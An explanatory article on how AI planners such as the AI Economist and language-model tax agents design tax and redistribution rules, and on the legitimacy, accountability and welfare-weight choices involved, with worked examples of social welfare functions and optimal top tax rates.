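# Legitimacy and accountability of AI-designed economic rules and institutions

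## How AI systems design economic rules, and what legitimacy and accountability mean

AI-designed economic rules are rules, such as tax schedules, redistribution formulas and auction formats, that a computer program finds by searching many candidates for the one that scores best on a stated goal. Economists have long derived such rules by hand, but a program can search for them in economies too complicated for that. A tax schedule binds people whether or not they agree to it, so the method raises two questions from political theory. Legitimacy concerns what gives anyone the right to impose a rule found by search, and accountability concerns who has to answer for the rule if it turns out badly.

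The best-known example is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). In the smallest version of its artificial economy, four simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. The simulation runs for ten "tax years" of 100 steps each. At the start of each year a planner, the part of the program that acts as the government, sets a marginal tax rate (the share taken from each further coin earned) for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers.

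The bracket boundaries stay at 9, 39, 84, 160, 204 and 510 coins throughout. A worker who earns 100 coins in a year therefore pays

T(100) = 9τ₁ + 30τ₂ + 45τ₃ + 16τ₄

where τ₁ to τ₄ are the rates in the four lowest brackets and the numbers in front of them are the coins that fall into each. The planner controls the seven rates and nothing else.

The workers and the planner both start untrained and improve through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A worker's reward rises with coins and falls with labor. The planner's reward measures how well the whole society is doing, and in one version it is equality multiplied by productivity. The planner observes incomes, holdings and market prices but not skill, much as a real tax office can observe earnings but not talent.

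The workers learned their responses without being programmed with them. Those with low building skill learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built. High earners learned to lower their total tax bill by concentrating their income in some years. As the workers adapted, the planner settled on an unconventional tax schedule, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets just below and just above. On the planner's own welfare measures, this schedule did better than no taxes, a version of the US federal schedule and a standard formula from optimal tax theory.

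### The steps of the design process

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that determines what people get based on what they do. Mechanism design means choosing the rule so that people who pursue their own interests still produce the outcome the designer wants. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. If the winner pays their own bid, buyers have reason to bid less than they think the item is worth. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, buyers do best by bidding what they think it is worth.

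Setting taxes is a nested problem, called two-level (or bilevel) optimization. The planner looks for the rates τ that maximize W(τ, a\*(τ)), where W is the welfare score and a\*(τ) is the workers' behavior once each is doing as well as possible under τ. Every change in τ changes a\*, so the planner and workers can keep adjusting to each other without ever settling. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by staggering the learning. The workers first practiced under random taxes, and the planner began to optimize in earnest only after roughly 30 million steps. When it started too early, it failed to improve because it was reacting to workers who had not yet learned to earn income.

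The whole process, from goal to working rule, has six steps, and people make a choice at each of them.

1. Choose an objective. Someone decides what quantity the planner is to maximize and whose interests count in it. Even where the AI learns its goal from people's stated preferences, as Tacchetti and colleagues point out, researchers still decide which groups to sample and which formula combines their answers.

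2. Build a simulator. Someone decides what the model economy contains and what the people in it can do. The workers in the AI Economist can shift income from year to year, for instance, but they cannot hide it.

3. Choose a rule class. Someone decides which forms of rule the planner may consider. Zheng and colleagues allowed seven brackets, one schedule for everybody and an equal rebate, so their planner could never have proposed a wealth tax or a child allowance.

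4. Optimize. Engineers decide how the search runs and when it has gone on long enough. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, observes that "convergence" in this literature usually means that training has stopped changing the policy. It seldom means that anyone has proved the result to be an equilibrium.

5. Deploy. A government or a company decides whether to adopt the result, and whether to treat it as advice or as binding.

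6. Revise. Someone decides how often the rule may change, on what evidence and at whose request. In the AI Economist the planner resets the rates every tax year without asking anyone, a power that a real legislature would have to decide to grant.

One result suggests that the first three steps shape the AI's "decision" more than the fourth does. Zheng and colleagues trained their planner repeatedly in twelve settings, which combined six worlds with two objectives, and measured how much the resulting tax schedules differed. Two runs in the same setting typically differed by 0.15 on their scale, and two runs in different settings by 0.57. The rates depended much less on chance variation in training than on what the researchers had fixed beforehand. Yet the researchers could not have predicted the rates from those choices, and they concede that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation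 of the schedules.

### Planners built on language models

Some newer planners need no training for the task. They give a written description of the economy to a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to respond to written instructions.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small Llama model to play both the tax authority and 100 workers. Each worker has a written biography and a skill level drawn from US census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The tax authority reads a summary of incomes, satisfaction and past results, then raises or lowers each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points. The model's parameters never change, but it improves because the program copies its best earlier attempts into the next set of instructions.

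With tax years long enough for workers to adjust, this planner reached about 90 percent of the best attainable welfare score. Its performance depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. In a separate test, removing the guidance to stay with schedules that had already worked cut the score from 84.9 to 63.0 percent of the optimum. Such guidance is written in plain English rather than in the code and reward functions of a trained planner, which makes it easier for outsiders to read but also easier for insiders to alter. Karten and colleagues also tried a "democratic" version in which workers vote each year to keep or replace the planner, though these workers are all simulated.

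Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar system, *TaxAgent*, on 50 simulated households over 120 months. They present the language model as a way to set taxes without contentious welfare calculations, since it can weigh economic data and trends more flexibly than a formula. They then score the results by multiplying equality by productivity, one of the formulas Zheng and colleagues gave their planner. Value judgments therefore remain, both in the scoring and in whatever the model absorbed during training.

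Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports an experiment in which four language models faced dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of the three dilemmas, one model was very reluctant to intervene, while the others mostly did. Instructions to reason from a particular moral principle readily changed one model's answers but had little effect on another's. These dilemmas are very different from tax policy, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a model would lean on redistribution. It does give a legislature using a model to design economic rules reason not to assume that the model is neutral, or that telling it which values to apply will ensure that it applies them.

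### Legitimacy and accountability, applied to one tax rate

Suppose a finance ministry runs an AI planner, the planner returns a marginal tax rate of 43 percent for a middle bracket, and the rate takes effect. Whether the rate is legitimate depends first on which sense of "legitimate" we mean.

Normative legitimacy is the right to make rules that people have a duty to obey. Without that right, they have no such duty. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the right exists. Either can exist without the other. Taxpayers might accept the 43 percent tax rate without a parliamentary vote because they think a computer has no friends to favor, or resent it even after months of parliamentary debate. Engel argues that legitimacy in everyday politics depends mostly on perception, because no voter can trace a single decision back to a single ballot.

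German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, sets a demanding standard for legitimacy in the normative sense. Any interference with freedom or property needs explicit authority in a statute, and officials who exercise public power must be appointed through a chain that leads back to parliament. A tax act that sets a 43 percent rate meets these requirements even if a program suggested the rate. An act that sets the rate at whatever the planner computes each January is much harder to reconcile with them, because the figure that binds taxpayers would come from a system nobody elected or appointed. The law allows exceptions for delegated power, but they require a specific justification, such as superior expertise.

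Political scientists also sort legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which rests on people's say in a decision, from output legitimacy, which rests on good results. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which rests on the quality of the procedure in between. The 43 percent rate has input legitimacy to the extent that voters or their representatives chose the planner's objective or approved its answer. It has throughput legitimacy if outside economists could inspect the simulator, those affected got a hearing, and officials followed the procedure they had announced. It has output legitimacy if it does what its makers promised in the actual economy. Output legitimacy is the natural argument for an AI planner, which is designed to score well, but until the rate takes effect, the score is only a model's forecast.

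It is an open question how much people value having a say for its own sake. In a laboratory experiment that Engel ran with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale, participants earned money at a tedious task and paid 30 percent of it in tax, which went to an organization on a list of ten. They could pay to have the recipient chosen by some form of vote instead of at random. The more influence a vote gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. This is only limited support for input legitimacy, because most participants also expected to like the recipients the others would pick. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred. If taxpayers think the same way, they might leave the 43 percent to a planner whose results they trusted, though a student experiment about donations is weak evidence for this.

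Accountability concerns what happens after the power is used. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines it as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. For the 43 percent rate, the forum might be a parliamentary committee, an audit office, a court or the electorate. The actor is harder to identify, because a trained planner produces a rate without reasons for choosing 43 percent over 40. A language model can generate reasons on request, but dismissal, a fine or a lost election would not be penalties for it. The actor therefore has to be a person or an organization, such as the minister who adopted the rate, the officials who set the objective or the firm that built the simulator.

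A ministry that publishes all of its code is transparent, but it is not accountable if no one has the power to question it. A sound mandate does not guarantee accountability either, since a body with the right to set a rate may not have to answer to anyone for how it does so.

### How far practice has gone

The 43 percent rate is imaginary, and as of December 2026 there is no known case of a government enacting tax rates or redistribution rules optimized by an AI planner. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". In 2025 Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom work on such systems at Google DeepMind, still described the field as "largely at a proof-of-concept stage" and did not recommend deployment. The closest thing to a live trial in their review is a set of experiments in which people played a redistribution game under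 AI-designed rules, some of them for real money. An early version of the AI Economist study also tested the planner's taxes on human volunteers, with what Tacchetti and colleagues call somewhat equivocal results.

Newer research is still confined to simulations. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) presents an improved planner and tests it on the wood-and-stone economy of the AI Economist. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) place a language model in six standard macroeconomic models, where it picks a policy action each turn and then receives the simulated consequences. They begin by warning that a language model can propose policies that sound reasonable but are inconsistent with how the economy behaves.

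Reinforcement learning already runs parts of some private markets. Rawat finds confirmed deployments in advertising auctions, ride-hailing and inventory control, but none in macroeconomic policy, where feedback is slow and nobody can cheaply or safely experiment on live decisions. The ride-hailing company DiDi uses learned values to help match drivers with passengers every two seconds, and in a two-week test across five cities the system raised drivers' income by about 1.3 percent. For drivers, this is an economic rule that an AI helped to shape, although a company imposed it and the learned part is one component of a matching system that already existed.

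Across the deployments Rawat surveys, improvements over the previous system range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while studies that use only simulation or historical data report improvements from tens of percent to more than a hundred percent. In one tax simulation in the survey, the reported improvement over the 2022 US federal income tax schedule is nineteenfold. No one should expect a change in tax rates to produce such a gain in a real country, and a figure that large probably has more to do with how the simulator works than with the tax itself.

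Governments use AI in taxation mostly to administer rules that people have written. China Daily's *China taps AI for tax system modernization drive* (2026) describes 16 measures in which the national tax authority is using AI to process taxes and fees faster, and Engel mentions software that steers audits toward suspicious returns. Such systems can treat taxpayers badly and raise their own legitimacy problems, but they don't change the tax rates set by the legislature.

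## Social welfare functions and the weights they put on people

A planner maximizes a single number, so whoever sets its objective has to decide how to combine many people's outcomes into one score. Economists call the formula that does this a social welfare function. Kasy (2023), in *The political economy of AI*, writes it as

W = F(v₁, …, vₙ)

where v₁ measures how well the first person is doing, v₂ the second, and so on for all n people. Two decisions come before the choice of F. Someone has to settle who is on the list (residents who are not citizens, for example, or future generations) and what v measures, which could be income, satisfaction or the opportunities open to a person.

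A person's welfare weight is the derivative of F with respect to that person's v:

ωᵢ = ∂F/∂vᵢ

A person's weight in a social welfare function is the amount by which the function's score rises when that person gains one small unit and nobody else's position changes. If the units are money and one person's weight is twice another's, moving a coin from the lower-weighted person to the higher-weighted one raises the score, even if almost half the coin's value is lost on the way.

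### Four functions and two plans

Suppose a government has to choose between two economic plans for a society of four people, and v is each person's income after tax. The equal plan leaves everyone with 10 coins. The unequal plan leaves them with 4, 8, 12 and 40. It produces more in total, but two of the four are poorer than under the equal plan.

The utilitarian sum adds the incomes, so the equal plan scores 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 and the unequal plan scores 4 + 8 + 12 + 40 = 64.

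The Nash product multiplies everyone's payoffs together, so the equal plan scores 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 and the unequal plan scores 4 × 8 × 12 × 40 = 15,360.

The minimum, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, is the income of the worst-off person. The equal plan scores 10 and the unequal plan 4.

The equality-times-productivity score multiplies a plan's equality by its productivity, which is total income. Equality is 1 − (n/(n − 1)) × Gini, where n is the number of people and the Gini index measures how far apart their incomes are. In the unequal plan, the gaps between the six pairs of people are 4, 8, 36, 4, 32 and 28 coins, which add up to 112. The Gini index counts each gap twice and divides by 2 × n × total income, giving 224 / (2 × 4 × 64) = 0.4375. Equality is then 1 − (4/3) × 0.4375 = 0.417, and the score is 0.417 × 64 = 26.7. The equal plan has no gaps,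 so its equality is 1 and its score is 1 × 40 = 40.

| Function | Equal plan | Unequal plan | Better plan | Weights at incomes of 4, 8, 12 and 40 (poorest person = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40 | 64 | Unequal | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Nash product | 10,000 | 15,360 | Unequal | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.1 |
| Minimum | 10 | 4 | Equal | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Equality times productivity | 40 | 26.7 | Equal | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

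The weights in the last column explain the verdicts. Under the Nash product, weights are inversely proportional to income. Under equality times productivity, they depend only on a person's income rank, and the richest person's weight is always zero, which few people would guess from the name. Raising the top income from 40 to 41 leaves the score at 26.7, because the gain in productivity and the loss of equality cancel exactly.

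The Nash product and equality times productivity disagree here because of that zero weight, although their other weights are similar. The richest person gains 30 coins under the unequal plan. Without that gain, the plan's Nash product would be 4 × 8 × 12 × 10 = 3,840, and the equal plan would score higher on both functions.

Much of the disagreement among these functions would disappear if redistribution did not reduce total income. Of all the ways to divide a fixed 40 coins, equal shares give the highest product, the highest minimum and the highest equality times productivity, while the sum is the same for every division. *Optimal Labor Income Taxation* (Piketty and Saez, 2012) shows that even a utilitarian would equalize incomes completely if taxes never changed what people earned and each further dollar added less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. In practice taxes do change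 what people earn, and the functions differ in how large a loss of total income a more equal division can justify.

### Inequality aversion

Economists often describe that willingness with a single number, η (eta), which measures inequality aversion. Each person's weight is proportional to income raised to the power −η:

weight ∝ income^(−η)

When η is 0, everyone has the same weight and the function is the plain sum. When η is 1, the function ranks outcomes exactly as the Nash product does. As η grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the minimum. In the four-person example, the preferred plan changes at an η of about 1.3, so a government that chose 1.2 would adopt the unequal plan and one that chose 1.4 would adopt the equal plan.

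A small transfer from a person with an income of 100,000 to one with an income of 20,000 shows what η means. If η is 1, the poorer person's weight is five times the richer person's, so the transfer raises the score as long as more than a fifth of the money arrives. The government would therefore accept a loss of up to 80 percent, whether through administration or because people work less. If η is 2, the ratio of the weights is 5² = 25, and the acceptable loss rises to 96 percent. At an η of 0.5 it is about 55 percent, and at 0 the government would accept no loss.

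People don't need training in economics to choose η when the question is put like this. They will choose different values of η, and each leads to different taxes.

### From a weight to a top tax rate

Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, give a formula that turns a welfare weight into the best tax rate for the highest earners:

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + ae)

Here g is the value society places on one more dollar for a top earner, compared with a dollar of public revenue. The number a describes how incomes are spread at the top, and equals the average top income divided by the gap between that average and the threshold where the top bracket begins. For the richest 1 percent of American taxpayers, with a threshold of about $400,000 and an average of about $1.2 million, a is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. The elasticity e is the percentage by which reported top incomes rise when earners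 keep 1 percent more of each additional dollar. Diamond and Saez use 0.25, a mid-range estimate, though economists dispute the figure.

The formula comes from weighing one gain against two losses. Suppose g is 0.5, the top rate is already 57 percent, and the government considers raising it by one percentage point. The average top earner has $800,000 of income above the threshold and would pay $8,000 more. Because g is 0.5, society counts half of that, $4,000, as a loss to the earner. Each top earner would also report about $7,000 less income, which would cost the government about $4,000 in tax. The gain equals the two losses combined, so the government has no reason to move the rate in either direction.

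With a = 1.5 and e = 0.25, three values of g give these rates:

| Weight on top earners (g) | Calculation | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 1.375 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.875 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.575 | 35% |

The facts about the economy are the same in all three rows. Diamond and Saez recommend a rate close to the one in the top row because they consider g small enough to ignore. They calculate that if weights are inversely proportional to consumption, a dollar for the average member of the top 1 percent in 2007 was worth 3.9 percent of a dollar for the median family. Using that figure instead of zero lowers the best rate by only about one percentage point. This is a good reply to a critic who objects to setting g at exactly zero, but it won't persuade someone who thinks high earners have a moral claim to much of what they earn and would set g at 0.5 or more.

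The 73 percent ceiling is a technical result. Above it, raising the rate reduces revenue, so a cut would benefit both top earners and the public budget. A rate above the ceiling therefore can't be optimal under any social welfare function that gives positive weight to both. Below the ceiling, the formula can't determine the rate until somebody chooses a value for g.

An observer also cannot infer g from an existing tax rate alone. The combined top rate in the United States was about 42.5 percent when Diamond and Saez wrote. With an elasticity of 0.25, that rate is optimal only if g is 0.72, but with an elasticity of 0.9, it is optimal if g is zero. A government might defend the rate because it values top earners' welfare or because it believes they respond strongly to taxes, and citizens would need to know which reason it had to hold it to account.

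People can also misread the weights behind a tax schedule at the bottom of the income scale. In *Derivations of Optimal Tax Formulas* (2011), an online appendix, Diamond and Saez consider how fast a government should withdraw benefits as people start to earn. In one version of their model, a weight of 3 on people without work and an elasticity of 0.5 give a withdrawal rate of 80 percent. The rate is that high because the government puts so much weight on people with no earnings, and fast withdrawal pays for a larger grant to them. But a low earner who keeps 20 cents of each further dollar might conclude that the government cares little about the poor.

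### The two objectives of the AI Economist

The planner in the AI Economist pursued one of two objectives. One was equality times productivity, as defined above. It depends only on coins, so the effort that workers put into earning them does not enter the score. The other objective, which Zheng and colleagues call "utilitarian", does count effort, because it adds up the workers' own rewards, or utilities, after multiplying each by a weight:

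W = Σ ωᵢuᵢ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/incomeᵢ

The label "utilitarian" is easy to misread. The simplest utilitarian function, as Piketty and Saez describe it, counts everyone's utility equally, but the AI Economist's version counts the utility of a worker with 10 coins ten times as much as that of a worker with 100. Zheng and colleagues state in their preprint that such weights encode "a welfare focus on low-income agents", and the first version of the study used the clearer name "inverse-income weighted social welfare".

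The weights make a large difference. The workers' own utility has an η of only 0.23, so a coin is worth nearly as much to a rich worker as to a poor one. With a plain sum of utilities, the planner would accept losing up to about 31 percent of a transfer from one worker to another with a fifth of the income. Weighting each worker's utility by inverse income raises the effective η to 1.23, if we hold the weights fixed during the transfer, and the acceptable loss to about 86 percent. A change of that size would be a major political decision in a real tax system, but the AI Economist made it by choosing one line of the objective.

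The planner beat an optimal-tax formula called the Saez tax, a version of the Diamond and Saez formula that sets a rate for every bracket, not only the top one. With four workers, the planner's taxes scored more than 8 percent higher than the Saez tax on the weighted sum and more than 12 percent higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were about 2 percent and 8.6 percent, respectively.

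An 8 percent higher score does not mean that anyone is 8 percent better off. Utility has no natural zero, and adding the same constant to every worker's utility would change the percentage without changing which tax is best. The gains in equality times productivity are easier to interpret because that score is in coins, but the comparison is less fair. The Saez tax used inverse-income weights throughout, and Zheng and colleagues adapted it to equality times productivity by adjusting only the elasticity in the formula. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from comparing a planner trained for that goal with a formula built for another one.

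The choice of objective also changed the ranking of the taxes that people had designed. The Saez tax always beat the schedule modeled on US federal rates on the weighted sum, but the US schedule often beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. In the early experiment with human volunteers, the AI-designed tax roughly tied with the Saez tax on equality times productivity and beat it on inverse-income weighted welfare, so whether the AI had improved on the economists' formula depended on which function the reader preferred.

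### Why no technical result selects the function

People who disagree about the four-person example agree on the facts. They know what everyone earns under each plan, and would learn nothing more from a better simulator or a longer search. Looking for a plan that leaves nobody worse off does not help either, because each plan is worse for two of the four people. Kasy states the general point: "There is no 'objective' way to pick welfare weights."

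Measurement might seem to offer a way out. If psychologists could establish how much an extra dollar adds to the wellbeing of rich and poor people, the weights would follow from data. Piketty and Saez write the weight on a person's dollar as

gᵢ = ωᵢ × G′(uᵢ) × uᵢ′ / p

where uᵢ′ is the wellbeing that the person gets from one more dollar, G′ expresses any extra concern for people whose wellbeing is low, ωᵢ is a further weight on the person, and p converts the result into public money. Only uᵢ′ even looks like something a scientist could measure, and Piketty and Saez argue that nobody can observe it and compare it across people. They add that society would probably refuse to act on it if somebody could, since it would mean giving more money to those who happen to enjoy spending it most. (They make an exception for needs such as medical costs.) They conclude that the curve economists use for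 utility is best understood as a statement of how much society values redistribution.

Mathematicians can also derive a welfare function from axioms, general principles that any acceptable function should satisfy. For instance, doubling one person's figures in every option doesn't change how the Nash product ranks the options, but it can change how the sum ranks them. This property of the Nash product is attractive to someone who doubts that we can compare one person's wellbeing with another's, but a drawback to someone who thinks that we can and should. Accepting the axiom is therefore a value judgment, even though the proof is technical.

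A deeper objection is that every function of this kind depends only on how people end up, while many people also care about how they got there. Piketty and Saez point out that standard welfare theory implies that governments should tax any characteristic correlated with earning ability. Height is a well-known example, and Diamond and Saez dismiss a height tax as obviously unacceptable because it violates a sense of fairness that basic models leave out. An AI planner with data on height and permission to use it could well find such a tax, which would be correct under its objective.

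The calculations can still help people choose a function. People seldom hold a firm view on η, but they may have one on whether a top rate of 73 percent or 35 percent is fair. Seeing what rate each function recommends can lead them to revise their principles or their view of the rate. *Top Income Taxation* (Lundberg 2024) analyzes the revenue, efficiency and welfare effects of top tax rates within one framework, so readers with different priorities can use the same results. AI planners are well suited to such comparisons because researchers can run the same program with different objectives. Kasy argues that the public needs transparency about objectives more than about algorithms, because even a very complicated program can have an objective simple enough to debate.

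Comparing results under different objectives can also show when the choice of objective matters. With four workers, the AI Economist's planner produced similar tax schedules under both objectives, so a legislature could have postponed choosing between them. With ten workers, the schedules diverged, with lower overall rates under equality times productivity, so a minister, a parliament or the voters would have had to choose.

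Whoever draws up the list of functions still has considerable power. Both of the AI Economist's objectives give extra weight to people with low incomes, so a legislature that saw only those two would not see which policy maximizes a plain sum of utilities. A longer list reduces that risk, but with enough functions an official can find one that justifies almost any rate below the ceiling. A government can guard against this by committing to a list before it sees the results and by letting its opponents add to the list.

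## Where the weights can come from

A finance ministry that wants to run an AI planner needs welfare weights. It could take them from official guidance, infer them from past policy, survey the public, or leave the choice to a language model or to the people whom the rule will bind.

### Official guidance

Some governments already use welfare weights when they compare the costs and benefits of a project. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, contains this formula:

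weight of a group = (national median income / the group's median income)^1.3

Officials first adjust incomes for household size. The exponent, 1.3, plays the role of η. A household on half the median income has a weight of 2^1.3 = 2.46, and one on twice the median has a weight of 0.41. Suppose a program costs the richer household £1,000 and brings the poorer one £200, an unweighted net loss of £800. After weighting, the gain counts as £492 and the cost as £406, so the program passes by £86.

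That verdict depends on the exponent. The Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. But its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers costs and benefits in later years, uses 1.0 for essentially the same quantity and cites estimates of up to 1.5. At 1.0, the gain counts as £400 and the cost as £500, so the program fails.

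Officials must present the weighted result next to the unweighted one, so a minister can see whether the weights changed the answer. An AI planner that only maximized the weighted total would not produce this comparison, but a ministry could get it by running the planner again with equal weights.

Official income weights lasted little more than a year in the United States. In November 2023 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analyzing regulations, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. The revised circular applied to rules proposed from March 2024 on, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and the Trump administration rescinded it in early 2025. That April, OMB's new director also replaced the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal spending with the 1992 version (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement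 of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

Critics had objected that the weights would distort decisions. *Why Office of Management and Budget's OMB Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* warns that agencies would considerably penalize households above the median income and cause substantial inefficiency if they weighted property losses. Under the British weights, for example, a flood barrier that saves £1,000 for each household with twice the median income would rank below one that saves £200 for each household with half the median income.

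*Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) argues that weights remove a bias, because they make a dollar of impact stand for the same amount of wellbeing whoever receives it. It was written by an analyst who worked on the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024. An agency that declines to choose weights in effect chooses equal ones. Kasy similarly points out that adding up plain sums of money treats an extra euro for a billionaire as equal to an extra euro for a starving person.

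Official weights have an identifiable author, and voters can remove the government that issued them. But a new government can also change the weights. A planner tied to the American guidance would have needed a new objective after one election, and its recommended rates would have changed even with no change in the economy.

### Past policy

A ministry might prefer to assume that the government has already revealed its weights. The inverse-optimum method starts from the taxes a country has and works out the weights under which those taxes would be the best possible. Economists who have developed it include François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro, Nathaniel Hendren, and Benjamin Lockwood and Matthew Weinzierl. For the top tax rate, it amounts to solving Diamond and Saez's formula for g instead of t:

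g = 1 − ae × t/(1 − t)

This is the calculation behind the g of 0.72 for the American top rate of 42.5 percent.

These weights have some democratic basis, because elected legislatures passed the taxes. But the method cannot distinguish a considered judgment from any other cause of a tax rate. If lobbyists persuaded Congress to cut the top rate to 35 percent, g would come out at 0.80, as though the public had come to care more about top earners. Kasy suggests reading such weights as a measure of "effective social power", meaning whose interests those in power represent. Read that way, they are useful for criticizing the tax system but doubtful as instructions to a planner.

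Weights inferred from a set of taxes may also leave the planner with little to recommend. With the same model of the economy and the same brackets, a planner that maximizes welfare using those weights will return those taxes. It can recommend something new only if it has other instruments, uses a different model or faces changed circumstances.

The AI Economist's COVID-19 study used a version of the method. In Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues' *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), simulated governors of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., decide how strictly to close their economies, and a federal planner decides how much money to pay residents directly. Each of them maximizes

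F = αH + (1 − α)E

where H rises as deaths fall, E rises with economic output, and α is the weight on health. A fully open state scores 0 on H and 1 on E, and a fully closed state scores the reverse.

To set α, Trott and colleagues simulated each state's actual restrictions and drew a curve, E = (1 − H)^x, through the outcome and the two extremes. They then chose the α that made the actual outcome the best point on the curve, which requires

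α/(1 − α) = x(1 − H)^(x − 1)

In a hypothetical state, restrictions scored 0.5 on health and 0.7 on the economy, with an x of 0.51 and an α of 0.42. If the governor had imposed looser restrictions and the state had scored only 0.3 on health along the same curve, α would have been 0.38, whether the governor had weighed lives against jobs or given in to restaurant owners.

Under the fitted weights, federal welfare in the simulation was 4.7 percent higher with the AI's policies than with the real ones, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments gained. The AI governors imposed tighter restrictions at the start and lifted them sooner, which led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Whether that trade-off is an improvement depends on α. The federal planner paid out about $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. Trott and colleagues had fitted the weights to the restrictions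 and not to the payments, so the fitting did not keep the planner's spending close to the real amount.

They then multiplied the federal government's odds on health, α/(1 − α), by four, which would raise an α of 0.5 to 0.8. With the virus, the economy and the search method unchanged, the planner now paid out about $4.4 trillion, roughly 125 times as much. Payments soften the economic damage of closing, so states that receive them close more strictly. A federal planner that puts more weight on preventing deaths will therefore borrow more to fund these payments.

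Trott and colleagues fitted the weights to compare AI and real policies by one standard, which is a reasonable use of the method. They do not endorse the resulting policies, and they write that anyone designing real policy this way should specify priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards. The subsidy figures strongly support that advice, because in this model an analyst who misread a government's motives by a factor of four would misdirect trillions of dollars.

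### Public opinion

Surveys and experiments can measure people's weights directly. In one common design, a spectator decides how to divide money between two strangers and keeps none of it. Suppose the strangers have $2 and $18, and the spectator can give them equal shares instead, but doing so shrinks the total. A spectator who would accept equal shares as low as $8 each has an η of 0.5. One who would accept as little as $6 each has an η of 1, and one who would accept as little as $3.60 each has an η of 2.

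It matters that spectators have nothing to gain. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), a study of MBA students, criticizes an earlier experiment in which Yale law students divided money between themselves and someone else. An estimated 78 percent of the law students put their own income first, so what looked like a preference for efficiency was partly self-interest. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) distinguishes in theory between people's self-interest and their views about society, since someone acting as social planner may give up some personal prosperity for a distribution they consider better. A survey meant to guide an AI planner should therefore ask what people want for society, which may differ from the tax they would like to pay.

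Many people will also want to know more than the two incomes. Did the richer stranger work for the money, and is the poorer one ill? Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed generalized welfare weights in 2016 to make room for such questions. The analyst does not derive the weights from a welfare function but sets them directly, and they can depend on need, effort, luck or anything else that society considers relevant. A small reform counts as an improvement if

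Σ ωᵢ × dVᵢ > 0

where dVᵢ is what the reform gives to person i, in money, and ωᵢ is that person's weight.

Suppose a reform takes 100 coins from someone who could work but prefers not to, and gives 80 to someone equally poor who is too ill to work. If both have a weight of 1 because their incomes are the same, the reform scores 80 − 100 = −20. If the public gives the ill person a weight of 1.5 and the other person 0.5, the reform scores (1.5 × 80) − (0.5 × 100) = 70. Weights can also rise for anyone who pays more tax than others with the same income, which would remove the case for taxing height.

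Weights based on public ideas of desert can reflect prejudice. A majority might put a low weight on immigrants, or wrongly believe that most poor people are idle. A legislature can forbid weights based on race or religion, much as constitutions restrict ordinary laws, but it cannot as easily correct false beliefs about who works hard.

Generalized weights are also hard to use in automated search. They measure the value of small changes to the current policy, while a planner compares whole tax schedules that may differ greatly. If the weights change with the policy, a series of small steps, each an improvement, can lead back to the original policy. A ministry could use such weights to test modest reforms, but they do not provide the single score that a planner needs.

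### The AI's own leanings

In the AI Economist, the weight the planner gives to redistribution comes only from its reward. Training may have given a language model weights of its own, and a ministry that asks it for a "fair" tax schedule without specifying weights will get whatever weights that training produced. Researchers have begun to measure these weights, mostly in models from 2024 and 2025, with conflicting results.

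In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), 20 models distributed tasks within a simulated community. Most favored total output and accepted severe inequality, although changes in framing easily altered their choices. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models to rate economic policies with varying predicted effects on growth, unemployment, inequality and other outcomes, to see how much weight they gave each outcome. Chupilkin describes the models as left-leaning and found the results remarkably consistent across models.

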